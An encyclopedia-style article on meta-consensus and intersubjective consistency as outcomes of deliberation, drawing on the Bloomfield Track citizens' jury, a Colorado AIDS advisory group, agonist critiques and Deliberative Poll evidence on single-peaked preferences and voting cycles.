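# Meta-consensus and Intersubjective Consistency as Outcomes of Deliberation

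## Why deliberation needs a test other than agreement

Meta-consensus and intersubjective consistency are two standards for judging what a group has achieved by discussing a public question. Both come from deliberative democracy, a school of political theory whose members think citizens or their representatives should talk through the reasons for their opinions before a democracy adds those opinions up. Deliberation here means discussion in which people weigh reasons together about a shared question and are open to changing their minds. This excludes sales pitches and chats among friends who agree from the start. Theorists draw the boundary in different places, and Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues (2010) complain in *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* that some commentators use the word for almost any communication.

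Deliberative theorists have worked out in some detail how people should deliberate, but they have had more trouble saying what deliberation should produce. The obvious answer, that everyone should end up agreeing, is hard to defend.

### Minipublics, considerations and preferences

Much of the evidence comes from minipublics, such as citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies. In a minipublic, a group of lay citizens deliberates on one issue for a fixed time, with a facilitator and balanced information. Organisers recruit the members by stratified random selection, a lottery adjusted so that the group resembles the wider population. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* reports that public authorities in 28 of the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries ran 716 such processes between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected citizens. *2025 review* (2026)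 reports that 58 began or finished in Germany in 2025, a count from researchers at the University of Wuppertal and the association Mehr Demokratie. The OECD describes the members' job as weighing evidence and deliberating "to find common ground", which leans towards agreement as the measure of success.

Researchers who study deliberating groups separate considerations from preferences. A consideration is a value, belief or experience that bears on a choice, and researchers measure it by asking how far a person agrees with a statement expressing it. A preference is a person's ranking of the options. Suppose four households share a yard and must choose between parking spaces, vegetable beds and leaving it alone. "The children need somewhere to play" and "nobody will water the beds in August" are both considerations. Anna and Ben both rank "leave it alone" first, Anna for the sake of the children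 and Ben because he expects the building work to be expensive. A vote would show that they agree but not why, so it would miss that Ben would change his mind if somebody offered to pave the yard for free.

### The ideal of rational consensus

The best-known standard for successful deliberation comes from Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher who wrote *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). Drawing on the American philosopher Joshua Cohen, he set out conditions for an ideal discourse, which Bächtiger and colleagues list. Everyone able to speak and act may take part, and all have the same chance to make or question claims without coercion. The discussion is public, and anyone may challenge its topic or rules. Participants mean what they say and yield only to what Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument". Since only argument can sway people under these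 conditions, if one position has the best arguments, everybody should come to accept it. For Cohen, a decision is democratically legitimate only if it could win "free and reasoned agreement among equals".

Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer make a decent case for the ideal of consensus in *The consensus paradox*, deriving it from the demand that deliberators justify themselves to one another. Offering someone a reason suggests that she ought to accept it, so anyone who justifies a policy to everyone is seeking general agreement, even if they do not expect to get it. Habermas himself expected such agreement to be rare. He compared rational discourses to "islands in the ocean of everyday praxis", and in his later political theory he accepted bargains and compromises as legitimate results.

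That concession partly answers the simplest objection, which is that people with different values do not converge however long they talk. An ideal that nobody reaches can still be used to compare one discussion with another. The more damaging objections concern how the pursuit of consensus affects participants. The political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young argued that calm, impersonal argument favors people practiced in it and disadvantages those who would make their point through testimony or a story. Young added that where one outlook dominates, the parties may sincerely agree on premises that hide an injustice. NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026) mentions the related charge that his theory of communication ignores imbalances of power.

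The task can also create pressure to agree. In 2004 the Citizens' Assembly in British Columbia had to draft a referendum question on electoral reform. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Mark Warren and Hilary Pearse on the assembly's closing stage, when members came under pressure to join a consensus so that they would have the most influence on the vote. An observer who counted only the final show of hands would have considered the deliberation a success.

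Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer think that even an honestly reached consensus harms later deliberation. In what they call the consensus paradox, deliberation aims at agreement, but agreement spoils the conditions for further deliberation. They suggest three mechanisms. With no opponent left to answer, people stop producing new arguments (stagnation). They also forget the old ones (forgetfulness), as John Stuart Mill warned would happen with any opinion that nobody contests. And they hesitate to dissent (conformism). In Solomon Asch's experiments, for example, subjects gave wrong answers to very easy questions after the experimenter's confederates had unanimously done the same. Consensus on one issue may also weaken deliberation on related ones. A parliament that bans abortion by consensus, on the ground that an embryo has human status, may face a decision on embryo research years later, when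 nobody has examined that premise for a long time.

How much weight this paradox deserves is unclear. It follows from two beliefs that many deliberative theorists hold, that disagreement sharpens reasoning and that reasoning should aim at agreement, and social psychology supplies the mechanisms. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer proposed testing it with experiments and comparisons of parliamentary debates, but reported no results of their own. Jürg Steiner and colleagues found that legislators give better reasons on less polarised issues, which seems to count against the paradox. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer reply that Steiner's team studied debate before a decision, whereas the paradox concerns debate after one. That is a fair reply, but the size of the effect is still unknown.

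### What the other tests miss

If agreement is a poor test, one alternative is to grade the discussion itself. Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced the Discourse Quality Index for this purpose in 2003. Coders grade what speakers say on seven indicators. The first three are participation, how fully speakers justify their demands, and whether the justification appeals to the common good or to a narrow interest. Three more measure respect towards groups, towards other speakers' demands and towards counterarguments. The last is whether speakers offer mediating proposals or hold to their positions. Coders can do this reliably. For level of justification, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between coders corrected for chance, ranged from 0.62 to 0.97.

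The scores show real differences between settings. In *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, Bächtiger and Lindell compared parliamentary debates in four countries with Europolis, a 2009 forum in which European citizens discussed migration. Sophisticated or in-depth justifications made up about 39% of the parliamentary material and about 10% of the citizens'. The rate of disrespect was 24% in the parliaments and 4% among the citizens. These figures do not show which group deliberated well, because nobody has established what percentage is enough. John Dryzek called the index "just a comparative measure".

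Coders check whether a speaker gives evidence and connects it to a conclusion, but they cannot judge whether the evidence is good. A speaker may use elaborate argument to hide a weak point. Coders also cannot reliably tell whether a speaker is sincere. In a House of Commons debate in 1998, a Labour member politely agreed with a Conservative that quotas lower standards, and cited the quotas for men that had operated for centuries. Coders going by the wording alone would count this irony as respect for a counterargument. Niemeyer and colleagues add that the index mostly scores individuals and then adds up the scores, so a group could score well without weighing all the relevant considerations.

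Opinion change is an imperfect test of deliberation, though it looks more promising than agreement because openness to persuasion is part of the definition of deliberation. People can change their minds for bad reasons. Niemeyer and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein's work on group polarisation, in which people talk with others who share their leaning and come away with a more extreme version of it. People may also change their opinions to conform. And if someone listens to everything, takes it seriously and keeps her original ranking, a test based on the number of changed minds would unfairly lower the discussion's score.

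In another approach, called truth-tracking, theorists judge deliberation by whether it brings a group closer to the right answer. That works when there is an answer to check against, as when a jury must decide who committed a burglary. There is no such answer for the shared yard, or for most questions that authorities give to minipublics. Someone outside the group would have to decide what counts as a good outcome, and people disagree about that. Some theorists avoid the need for an outside judge by treating truth as something the group constructs together, but Niemeyer and colleagues object that this version has no formal measure of quality.

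### The two outcomes Niemeyer and Dryzek proposed

The philosopher James Bohman saw a standing dilemma in deliberation, since no one can guarantee both good procedure and good outcomes. In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) argued that the two conflict only because consensus and truth-tracking are standards from outside the procedure. They looked for results that good procedure should itself produce, and proposed meta-consensus and intersubjective consistency.

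Meta-consensus is agreement on which values, beliefs and options are legitimate and relevant, without agreement on which should win. People can reach it on any of the three separately. Niemeyer and Dryzek derive it from the demand that deliberators look beyond their private concerns and engage with competing views, which Hannah Arendt called "enlarged thinking". Someone who has done this can hardly keep treating the other side's concern as irrelevant. In the yard, a neighbour who still wants parking would grant that the children's play matters, and the neighbour with children would grant that finding a parking space does too. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer count meta-consensus as a softened form of the consensus ideal and argue that such forms inherit the paradox to the degree that they bring agreement. The danger seems smaller with meta-consensus, because people who still disagree about what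 to do have opponents to keep them alert, but an agreed list of relevant concerns could go stale in the same way.

Intersubjective consistency requires two people to agree on preferences as much as they agree on considerations. (Niemeyer and Dryzek called this ideal "inter-subjective rationality" in 2007.) The procedural argument for it is that deliberation requires preferences to respond to reasons, and meta-consensus gives everyone the same stock of reasons. Two people who assess those reasons alike should then rank the options alike, and two who assess them differently should differ over the options to a similar degree. Niemeyer and Dryzek borrow from Seyla Benhabib the thought that reasoning from everyone's standpoint forces "a certain coherence upon one's own views". They accept that Anna and Ben, who make the same choice for unrelated reasons, fall short of this standard, as does any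 working compromise of that kind. They argue that such agreements tend to break when the issue shifts. Careful people with the same reasons might still rank the options differently. One could reply that some further belief divides them, but that reply works only if the researchers asked about that belief.

### Rank correlation

Checking for consistency requires a measure of how far two people agree, usually a correlation. For rankings, it runs from plus 1, when two people put the options in the same order, to minus 1, when one person's order is the reverse of the other's. Zero means that, on balance, the two rankings neither agree nor oppose each other.

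In 2000, twelve people sat on a four-day citizens' jury about the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in north-eastern Australia. Each juror ranked five options before and after deliberating, with 1 for the best. Niemeyer and Dryzek report every juror's rankings.

| Option | A before | K before | F before | A and K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay bitumen | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
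| Upgrade with gravel | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Stabilise steep slopes | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Leave as it is | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Close the road | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Spearman's formula, a standard way to compute a rank correlation when there are no ties, squares the difference between two people's ranks for each option and adds up the squares. With *n* options and a sum of squares *S*, the correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), or 1 − *S*/20 for five options. Before deliberation, A's and K's ranks differ by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, so *S* is 40 and the correlation is −1. Afterwards the two jurors have identical rankings, so *S* is 0 and the correlation is +1.

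Before deliberation, A's and F's rankings of the five options differ by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4 places. The squares of these differences add up to 20, which gives a correlation of exactly 0. Yet both jurors put the four options that keep the road in the same order, and disagree only about where to rank closing it, which A puts first and F last. Two rankings can therefore have a good deal in common and still have a correlation of 0. The correlation also depends on the number of options. If two people's rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring options, their correlation is 0.9 with five options and 0.5 with three.

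Researchers also compute a correlation for considerations by comparing how two people sort a set of statements from "most agree" to "most disagree". The Bloomfield jurors sorted 42 statements. Averaged over all pairs of jurors, the correlation for considerations rose from 0.45 before deliberation to 0.52 after it, and the correlation for preferences rose from 0.13 to 0.72.

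## Three kinds of meta-consensus

The Bloomfield jurors' rankings show what each of them wanted done about the road, but not why. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, published a year before *The Ends of Deliberation*, Dryzek and Niemeyer drew on the political theorist Jon Elster to trace preferences back to values (what matters most) and beliefs (what a policy will do to the things that matter). People can therefore agree about values, beliefs or preferences, and in each case they can agree on the answer or only on what the disagreement is about.

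| | Consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values (normative) | Which values should come first | That the disputed values are legitimate |
| Beliefs (epistemic) | What effects a policy will have | That the disputed beliefs are credible and relevant |
| Preferences | What to do | Which options are acceptable and how they relate to one another |

Dryzek and Niemeyer wanted to settle a dispute between theorists who think consensus makes decisions legitimate and pluralists who value disagreement and distrust attempts to end it. They accepted pluralism in values, beliefs and preferences, and looked for consensus at the meta-level.

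Recognising a value as legitimate means accepting that it may count in a decision, without saying how much. This is a weaker requirement than the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. For example, a Christian may support religious toleration because each person answers to God for their own faith, and a secular liberal may support it because force cannot change beliefs. Under normative meta-consensus, they could reject each other's principles and still accept that both belong in the discussion.

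For Dryzek and Niemeyer, a belief is credible if others accept that a person could reasonably hold it. It must also be relevant to the issue. One of their examples is a polluted neighbourhood where residents report illnesses that epidemiological studies do not confirm. The residents may be mistaken, or the studies may set too demanding a statistical threshold. With epistemic meta-consensus, officials and residents would stop ridiculing each other's evidence and could ask what precautions make sense while the question stays open. Without it, they would be more like the opposing sides in the dispute over genetically modified crops, who differ on what counts as knowledge.

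Preference meta-consensus has two parts. People may agree on which options are acceptable, and they may agree on how to arrange them, for instance along one scale from most to least vehicle access. When everyone's ranking fits such a scale, theorists call the preferences single-peaked.

### The Bloomfield Track

The track supposedly serves an isolated community at its northern end, but tourists use it more. The rainforest around it has World Heritage status. The jury had five options, ranging from sealing the track with bitumen, which would allow the most vehicle access, to closing it and rehabilitating the land. If the track were left as it was, only four-wheel-drive vehicles could use it.

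Niemeyer and Dryzek collected 42 statements from interviews, media coverage and parliamentary reports, and inferred the reasons behind the rankings from how each juror sorted them. They used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups people who sort the statements similarly and produces an idealised position for each group. This gave four positions, though no juror necessarily held any of them in full.

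| Position | Value put first | Does the road benefit the community? | Does it damage the environment? | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatist | Community | No | No | Keep it as it is |
| Preservationist | Environment | No | Yes | Close it |
| Optimist | Community | Yes | No | Upgrade it |
| Propitiatist | Environment | Yes | Yes | Upgrade it |

Pragmatists doubted the evidence on both sides and saw little point in closing a road that already existed. Preservationists focused on long-term, interconnected ecological damage. Optimists saw road building as progress that would help both people and nature. Propitiatists (to propitiate is to appease) had taken on both camps' public arguments. They were anxious about the whole issue, including the reef below the track and residents' access, and hoped that a better road surface would reduce soil runoff into the sea.

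Optimists and Propitiatists wanted the same outcome for different reasons. They put different values first and disagreed about whether the road harmed the environment, but they would have voted the same way in a choice between upgrading the road and closing it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Preservationists and Propitiatists wanted opposite outcomes, although both put the environment first and believed that the road damaged it. They disagreed about whether the road did the community any good and whether an upgrade would repair the damage, which are questions of fact.

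Niemeyer and Dryzek partly constructed these positions. They adjusted the factors by judgement to match the outcomes that jurors preferred as closely as possible, so the table probably makes the link between reasons and preferences look neater than it was. The 2006 article describes the same dispute with only three positions, in which the Optimists put the environment first. The table is good evidence that such combinations of values, beliefs and preferences make sense, but weaker evidence about how many people hold them.

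Before deliberating, the jurors' preferences did not always match their positions. Seven of the twelve were closest to the Preservationist position, but only two jurors ranked closing the road first, so at least five of the seven preferred another option. By the end, nine were closest to the Preservationists and three to the Pragmatists. Seven ranked closure first, whereas no option had been the first choice of more than four at the start. The group moved toward one end of the range rather than settling on a compromise, though five jurors still preferred to keep the road.

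The three kinds of meta-consensus developed differently over the four days. Meta-consensus on values existed from the beginning. No position was hostile to the community or the environment, which fits the psychologist Milton Rokeach's finding that people mostly accept the same basic values but rank them differently. Many jurors had assumed that the community and the environment could gain only at each other's expense, but they came to doubt this.

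The jurors changed which beliefs they considered credible and relevant. At first, these included the claims that erosion from the track was permanently damaging the coral reefs and that the track gave residents important access. When asked to react to the statements without ranking them, all the jurors agreed with both claims before deliberating and disagreed with both afterwards. They had learned of an alternative inland route, and they worried less about the reef than about the housing and business development that a road would bring into the rainforest. Niemeyer and Dryzek infer the shift in meta-consensus mainly from what jurors said during deliberation and in exit interviews, which is weaker evidence than the rankings. On preferences, the jurors came to see the decision as a choice between closing the road and all the other options.

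### Agreement obtained by campaigning

The two claims that the jurors dropped are a problem for the view that meta-consensus is good in itself. Before the jury met, its members already agreed that reef damage and residents' access were what mattered. Campaigners on opposing sides had publicized those claims because they stirred strong feelings. Niemeyer and Dryzek call this symbolic politics, a term from the political scientist Murray Edelman, who studied how elites attach their preferred outcomes to popular symbols. This agreement came from the campaigners' competing publicity, and the jurors abandoned it over four days of examining the issue.

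Something similar may have happened over Australia's proposal to become a republic. Researchers ran a deliberative poll on it, surveying a sample of citizens before and after a discussion, and found that people's preferences had a shared structure even before they deliberated. Iain McLean and colleagues credited this to the prominence of the issue, but Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect manipulation. Monarchists had joined republicans who wanted a directly elected president in attacking the proposed model, in which voters would not choose the president, as a "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer think this led people to arrange the options from elitist to non-elitist. After deliberation, the main scale ran from republican to monarchist. Both explanations fit the data, so this is only a possible example of manipulation.

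Dryzek and Niemeyer therefore argue that we should scrutinize both the content of a meta-consensus and how people arrived at it, giving more credit to one that comes from relatively uncoerced dialogue than to one that partisans have engineered. They suggest Habermas's conditions for free discussion as a possible standard, and think that pluralists who reject those conditions as a route to full consensus should find them easier to accept for judging a meta-consensus.

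The condition is sensible, but it exposes meta-consensus to much the same problem as one they raise against relying on ordinary consensus, that nobody can easily judge its content without looking at the procedure behind it. An observer who finds that a group agrees on the relevant considerations must still ask whether the discussion was free, and cannot take the agreement alone as proof that it was.

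### Deep conflict in Colorado

The Bloomfield jurors shared their basic values from the start, which made normative meta-consensus easy. Dryzek and Niemeyer's harder case comes from Colorado, where 60 to 70 people met monthly and then weekly to advise the state government on HIV and AIDS. The group included gay activists, people with AIDS, and fundamentalist Christians active in campaigns against gay rights. In 1992 Colorado's voters had passed a ballot initiative that stopped state and local governments from explicitly protecting the civil rights of gay men and lesbians.

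The two sides could not agree on what the issue was. One gay activist refused to go on until the group had dealt with the need to shift the discussion "from a moral issue to a public health issue". A fundamentalist answered that people who did not see a moral issue would go on putting themselves in danger. Everyone wanted less illness and death, but for a long time this did not help them agree. They made progress only after each side realised that it would not change the other's values. They then agreed in writing that in communities with a range of moral perspectives, prevention methods need to suit that range. The recommendations included moral education in schools, which gay activists still disliked, and sexually explicit material aimed at gay men, which the fundamentalists still disliked.

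In the theory's terms, they reached a normative meta-consensus without any consensus on values. They also did not come to respect each other's identities, since the fundamentalists still believed that the state should deny gay people protection. Dryzek and Niemeyer conclude that respect for persons may not matter if people can accept that the other side's values will enter into policy. A Christian who hates the sin and loves the sinner respects the person but refuses to give the person's values any place, so either kind of respect can exist without the other.

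This is only one case, and the mediator who ran the meetings wrote one of the two accounts they rely on. He had reason to present them as a success. Even so, the specific measures are hard to explain as a bargain between people who had secretly agreed all along.

### Who may rule a value or belief out

A meta-consensus that admitted every position would be useless, and Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge that some must be excluded, such as Nazi values, "crackpot science" and a preference for the suffering of others. It remains unclear who decides in less obvious cases.

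An existing constitution can decide which options are acceptable. Judicial review, in which judges strike down laws, rests on the idea that some policies are unacceptable even when a majority wants them, such as those that violate basic rights. In Dryzek and Niemeyer's example, the German constitution rules out choosing an extreme right party. Many deliberative democrats would rather have people reach such limits by discussing them. That seems risky when an option would harm a minority that has few members in the discussion, and a court at least gives its reasons in public. A limit on options also restricts people less than a limit on values, because someone who may not vote for a policy can still explain in the discussion why they want it.

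Philosophers have proposed tests for which values a meta-consensus should accept. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson ask citizens to give reasons that people who disagree with them could accept, and they work out what this implies for particular policies such as abortion. Dryzek and Niemeyer think this "overspecifies" the meta-consensus, because theorists end up doing the participants' work. They also gather seven tests from pluralist writers. A value qualifies to the degree that it is free of dogmatism and resentment, does not deny other people's identity, goes beyond private desire, does not subordinate others, acknowledges that it is defined against other values, and does not claim superior rationality for itself. The Colorado agreement passes only the tests on resentment, subordination and acknowledging other values. Dryzek and Niemeyer still consider that agreement worthwhile, so they cannot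 mean that every value must pass all seven tests.

Racist values are a harder case. Dryzek and Niemeyer say that civil rights activists might have blunted their own campaign if they had admitted such values to a meta-consensus early on. But they point out that Martin Luther King, while rejecting the racial hierarchy, appealed to the Declaration of Independence and the Bill of Rights, which white Southerners also revered. This usefully distinguishes rejecting a value from rejecting the people who hold it, though it depends on finding some other value that both sides share.

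For beliefs, Dryzek and Niemeyer propose excluding any claim backed only by science that partisans have funded or carried out. On climate change, this excludes the sceptical studies financed by the fossil fuel industry and, as they acknowledge, the alarmist studies of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research organisation. They do not want the test to silence the residents of the polluted neighbourhood, who also have an interest in the outcome. They argue that residents begin with actual cases of illness and then speak up, whereas companies begin with an interest and look for evidence. The difference is real, but the test handles it clumsily, because it would bar a sound study with a partisan sponsor until someone independent repeated it, and disputants will not always agree on who is a partisan.

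Niemeyer and Dryzek see the American dispute over teaching evolution and creationism in schools as lacking epistemic meta-consensus, since neither side accepts the other's belief as credible. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that where faith confronts science, both sides might make progress by recognising that they are partly disputing values. A biologist could accept that parents have a legitimate interest in how schools treat their religion. This would help with how teachers speak to religious pupils, but a school must still decide what to teach in biology lessons. A biologist would have good grounds to refuse to call creationism a credible account of the origin of species.

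The philosopher Michael Fuerstein's *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct* (2014) helps explain why that refusal is not a failure. He compares consensus to falling asleep, which people achieve only by attending to something else. If deliberators wanted only agreement, they would have no reason to argue for one position over another. They argue because they think some positions have better support. He says the same holds when they discuss what should count as a relevant consideration or a fair compromise. Scientists' agreement is valuable because each of them followed the evidence, and we would trust them less if they had adjusted their claims in order to agree. On this view, people should judge a belief on its merits, and the other side's willingness to accept it is not a reason to hold it.

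Fuerstein also doubts that shared values do much to resolve disputes. He takes two principles from Gutmann and Thompson's discussion of abortion, that innocent people should not be killed and that women have a basic liberty to control their own bodies. Both sides can accept both principles, and most of the dispute is about what they mean and how to weigh them. So normative meta-consensus may be easy to reach when the values are abstract, as they often are. Dryzek and Niemeyer claimed only that it helps people reach a joint decision, not that it would end a dispute, and Colorado is some evidence for their claim. But Fuerstein's objection does apply to a facilitator who sets out to produce a list of values that everyone can sign. It is a weaker objection to a researcher who checks afterwards whether people who argued sincerely ended up with such a list.

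His view is also limited by its assumption that political questions have better and worse answers that do not depend on what people want. This is more plausible for questions like how old the earth is than for questions like how much rainforest is worth clearing for a road.

### The agonist objection

Agonists regard conflict as a permanent part of politics. They want democracy to tame it, so that people who might have been enemies treat each other as adversaries with a right to fight for their positions. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000) makes their case against the deliberative democrats Rawls and Habermas, but her argument applies at least as strongly to meta-consensus.

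Mouffe begins with the criticisms that Rawls and Habermas make of each other. Rawls claims that his principles of justice do not rest on any disputed philosophy, and Habermas replies that Rawls's ideas of the person and of the "reasonable" do. Habermas claims to lay down only a procedure, and Rawls replies that nobody can design a procedure without some view of what should come out of it. Mouffe thinks both criticisms are correct, and she explains why using the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people can follow a rule together only if they already share practices and judgements. She concludes that a procedure for discussion carries the commitments of the way of life it grew out of, so it is never neutral between that way of life and others. When two ways of life really conflict, arguments cannot settle the matter, and, as Wittgenstein wrote, "At the end of reasons comes persuasion."

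If she is right, whoever decides which values are legitimate and which beliefs are credible is exercising power, even when everybody present consents. Calling these limits rational makes this worse, because people whose views fall outside them then look unreasonable when they have in fact been defeated. This seems more serious for a meta-consensus than for a decision. A group that loses a vote on a road can argue its case again next year, but if the others have agreed that its concern is not legitimate, it has lost the argument it would have used. The Bloomfield jury set aside reef damage after four days of evidence. A resident outside the jury who still feared for the reef would have found that twelve strangers had excluded the subject from discussion.

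Mouffe accepts that democracy must limit which confrontations count as legitimate, but she asks people to acknowledge that the limits are political and stop presenting them as demands of morality or reason. Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that these limits amount to a normative meta-consensus, since Mouffe refuses to accept differences that subordinate people, and her distinction between adversaries and enemies separates those whose values must be heard from those whose values need not be. Elsewhere she grants that pluralist democracy needs a certain amount of consensus, which will always be a "conflictual consensus" because people interpret its principles differently.

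Other philosophers have questioned whether Mouffe's position is consistent. Knops (2012), in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, argues that her claim that universal rational consensus is impossible is itself a universal claim, which she supports with reasons and offers for everyone's agreement. Gürsözlü had defended her by replying that agonists openly present their view as one more partial project competing for dominance, so they can share principles without claiming that those principles are universal. Knops answers that this does not remove the original contradiction. He seems to be right about the wording of her claim, but Mouffe could withdraw the word "impossible" and say only that every agreement so far has excluded someone. That would be just as much of a worry for people who draw up lists of legitimate values.

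Knops more usefully suggests treating the agonist's challenge as a moment within deliberation, when someone points out whom the existing agreement leaves out and the group moves from a more partial consensus to a less partial one. This requires consensus to come in degrees, as Dryzek and Niemeyer also say it does. *The Uneasy Alliance between Consensus and Democracy* (2015) similarly rejects the idea that consensus is an unattainable and undesirable absolute. It grants agonists that consensus can pressure people to assimilate and can marginalize their perspectives, but points out that people also need some consensus to will anything in common. If agreement is partial and open to revision, people can share a frame and still contest what belongs in it. In the yard that four households share, the neighbours could agree that play, parking and noise all matter, and one of them could still demand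 next spring that the others take the hedgehogs seriously.

The reply works only if people can reopen the frame in practice. But people who can challenge the terms of a discussion at any moment may never decide anything, and Dryzek and Niemeyer criticise agonists for leaving their consensus so loosely specified. They propose different approaches for different conflicts. The meta-consensus should stay contestable where identities clash in a divided society, and should be stable where people have a deep moral disagreement. Where only interests compete, the task is to uncover an agreement that partisans have hidden.

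The Colorado case shows how hard it is, though, to decide which kind of conflict is at hand. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe the values on each side as basic to the participants' identities, but then classify the case as a moral disagreement, which calls for stability. The stability they found there covered only AIDS policy. When a discussion after the agreement turned to whether being gay is a lifestyle choice, the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

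## Agreement on the structure of the choice, and voting cycles

The Bloomfield jurors ended up partly agreeing on how their options were related while still disagreeing about which was best. The philosopher Christian List and others argue that people who deliberate tend to arrange the options along one shared dimension, and that this kind of agreement lets majority voting give a clear result where it might otherwise produce a cycle.

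### A cycle with three jurors

Suppose three jurors must choose between three of the Bloomfield options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | Close | Stabilise | Bitumen |
| Juror 2 | Stabilise | Bitumen | Close |
| Juror 3 | Bitumen | Close | Stabilise |

Jurors 1 and 3 prefer closing the road to stabilising it, so closing wins that vote by 2 to 1. Stabilising beats bitumen with the votes of jurors 1 and 2, and bitumen beats closing with the votes of jurors 2 and 3. Each juror has an orderly ranking, but the majority does not, because every option loses to another. This is a voting cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. A cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the chair holds two votes in a row and sends the winner of the first into the second, the option left out of the first vote always wins.

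The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options, every method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking must violate at least one of five modest conditions: it accepts any set of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, compares two options only by how people rank those two, does not simply copy one person's ranking, and never produces a cycle. The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that democracy could offer little more than a peaceful way to change rulers.

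If juror 3 instead ranks bitumen first, stabilising second and closing third, the cycle disappears. Stabilising beats closing with the votes of jurors 2 and 3, and beats bitumen with the votes of jurors 1 and 2. Juror 3 still likes bitumen best, but all three rankings now fit one line, which runs from closing through stabilising to bitumen in order of vehicle access. Each juror has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. With three options, this means that nobody ranks the middle one last. In the original table each option was somebody's last choice, so no ordering of the options would have made the preferences single-peaked.

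Duncan Black showed in 1948 why single-peaked preferences prevent cycles. If an odd number of voters are arranged along the line by their favourite options, the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other, beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. The median voter prefers this option to any option on its right. So does everyone to the median voter's left, because the options on the right are further from their own favourites in the same direction. Together they form a majority. The same reasoning applies to options on the left. An option that beats all others in this way is called a Condorcet winner.

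Three of the real Bloomfield jurors, A, K and F, illustrate the result. A's and K's initial rankings were exact opposites, yet all three jurors' rankings are single-peaked when the options are ordered by vehicle access. F is the median voter, and F's favourite, leaving the track as it was, would have beaten each of the other options by 2 to 1. So people can disagree about as much as possible and still have single-peaked preferences. Unlike single-peaked preferences, intersubjective consistency does not rule out voting cycles, even when how far people agree on reasons perfectly matches how far they agree on rankings.

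### How discussion might line up the options

In 2002 List distinguished substantive agreement, in which people rank the options alike, from meta-agreement, in which they share a view of what the choice is about but may want opposite things. Meta-agreement is close to the part of preference meta-consensus that concerns how options relate to one another, but it is narrower because it requires a single dimension.

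In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues describe three steps from discussion to single-peaked preferences, using energy as an example. First, participants come to see the decision as a trade-off between cost and the environment, since some sources are cheap but dirty and others clean but expensive. Then they learn where each option falls on that dimension, with coal at one end, wind at the other and natural gas between them. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the rest by their distance from it. Someone who cares most about the environment would choose wind, then gas, then coal.

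Preferences could also become single-peaked if participants learned which ranking is typical of the politicians they identify with and copied it. If the politicians' rankings were single-peaked along one dimension, the participants' rankings would be too. Voting would work just as well, but the participants would have done much less thinking.

### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

Hardly any large group has perfectly single-peaked preferences, so List and colleagues measure how close a group comes. Their score is the largest share of the group that fits a single line. The three jurors in the cycle score 2/3, since any two of them fit a common line but all three do not. That is the lowest possible score for three options when nobody ranks two options equal. There are *k*! ways to rank *k* options, and each line fits 2ᵏ⁻¹ of them, so the minimum is 2ᵏ⁻¹/*k*!. It falls to 1/3 for four options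 and 2/15 for five, which makes scores hard to compare between issues with different numbers of options.

Their data come from nine Deliberative Polls, including the one on the Australian republic. In this format, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing materials and meets for a weekend. Participants question panels of competing experts and talk in randomly assigned small groups, where moderators steer them neither towards consensus nor away from it. The nine polls covered thirteen issues on which participants ranked three or more options. These are six of the thirteen.

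| Issue | Participants | Options | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing property-tax revenue between towns, New Haven | 132 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Electricity supply, Texas (one of six polls) | 192 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Goals for electricity supply, Texas (one of three polls) | 232 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Passenger service at New Haven's airport | 132 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Australia's head of state | 343 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
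| The future of the British monarchy | 258 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The score rose by an average of 0.10 across all thirteen issues, but the gain depended on salience, meaning how much public attention the issue had already received. The gain averaged 0.14 on the seven least salient issues and 0.12 on the three in between. There was no average gain on the three most salient issues, which were the airport, the Australian referendum and the monarchy. List and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people have already discussed such issues at home and at work. The most salient issues also had only three options, which leaves less room for improvement, but the pattern remained when they adjusted for the minimum score.

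The gains did not come from people agreeing more about what to do. List and colleagues write that participants came to "agree about what they are disagreeing about". In one Texas poll, 112 of the 156 people with a clear first choice initially chose energy conservation. By the end, only 79 of the 225 with a clear first choice did, and the rest had spread out over coal, gas and renewable energy. The score in that poll still rose from 0.37 to 0.50. Across the thirteen issues, agreement on first choices fell slightly on average, and it tended to fall more where the score rose more.

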